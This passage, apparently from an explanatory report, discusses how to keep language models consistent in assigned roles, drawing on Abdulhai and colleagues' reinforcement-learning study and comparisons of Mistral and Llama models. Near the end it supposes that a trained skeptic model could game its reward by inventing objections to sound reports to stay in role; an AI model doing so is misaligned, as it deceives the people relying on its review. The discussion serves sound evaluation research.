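Choosing another model can make a large difference, as Mistral's lead over Claude in TRUST suggests. But a model that does well in one role may do worse in another. Abdulhai and colleagues found that, before any training, Mistral 7B stayed true to its description more often than Llama 3.1 8B as a therapy patient (86% v 66% of lines), but less often as a student (73% v 82%). If the company tries many models, the best one may have won partly by luck, so the company should test that model again on new reports.

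Training is the most demanding option. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding each line that a judge model found consistent with the description. They report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients, and it stayed high in long dialogues. The 55% figure is hard to reconcile with these gains, which imply that inconsistency fell by 72% to 96% if the gains are measured from the scores in the paper's table of untrained models.

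To train a skeptic, the company would have to reward consistency with the assigned role, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, because a skeptic that argued for acceptance throughout would still be perfectly consistent with its own earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues measured both kinds of consistency. In casual conversation, the untrained Llama model scored 99% for consistency with its earlier lines but only 62% for consistency with its description.

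None of the three roles Abdulhai and colleagues studied was adversarial. The patient came closest, because it had to stay depressed or anxious while a therapist tried to help. Untrained models in this role often seemed "cured" after a few turns. But a patient doesn't have to argue against the facts, and Dietrich considers this kind of gradual drift different from the overrides he found in TRUST. Abdulhai and colleagues also trained only one small model and reported results on the same measure they rewarded in training. Human raters checked ten dialogues from the trained model, and their judgments supported the reported improvement.

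They also warn that their method may penalize justified changes. Similarly, a skeptic could learn to invent objections to sound reports, because an invented objection keeps it in its role as well as a real one does. The reward would therefore also have to depend on whether the skeptic is right about the report. The company would also need a model it can train itself.
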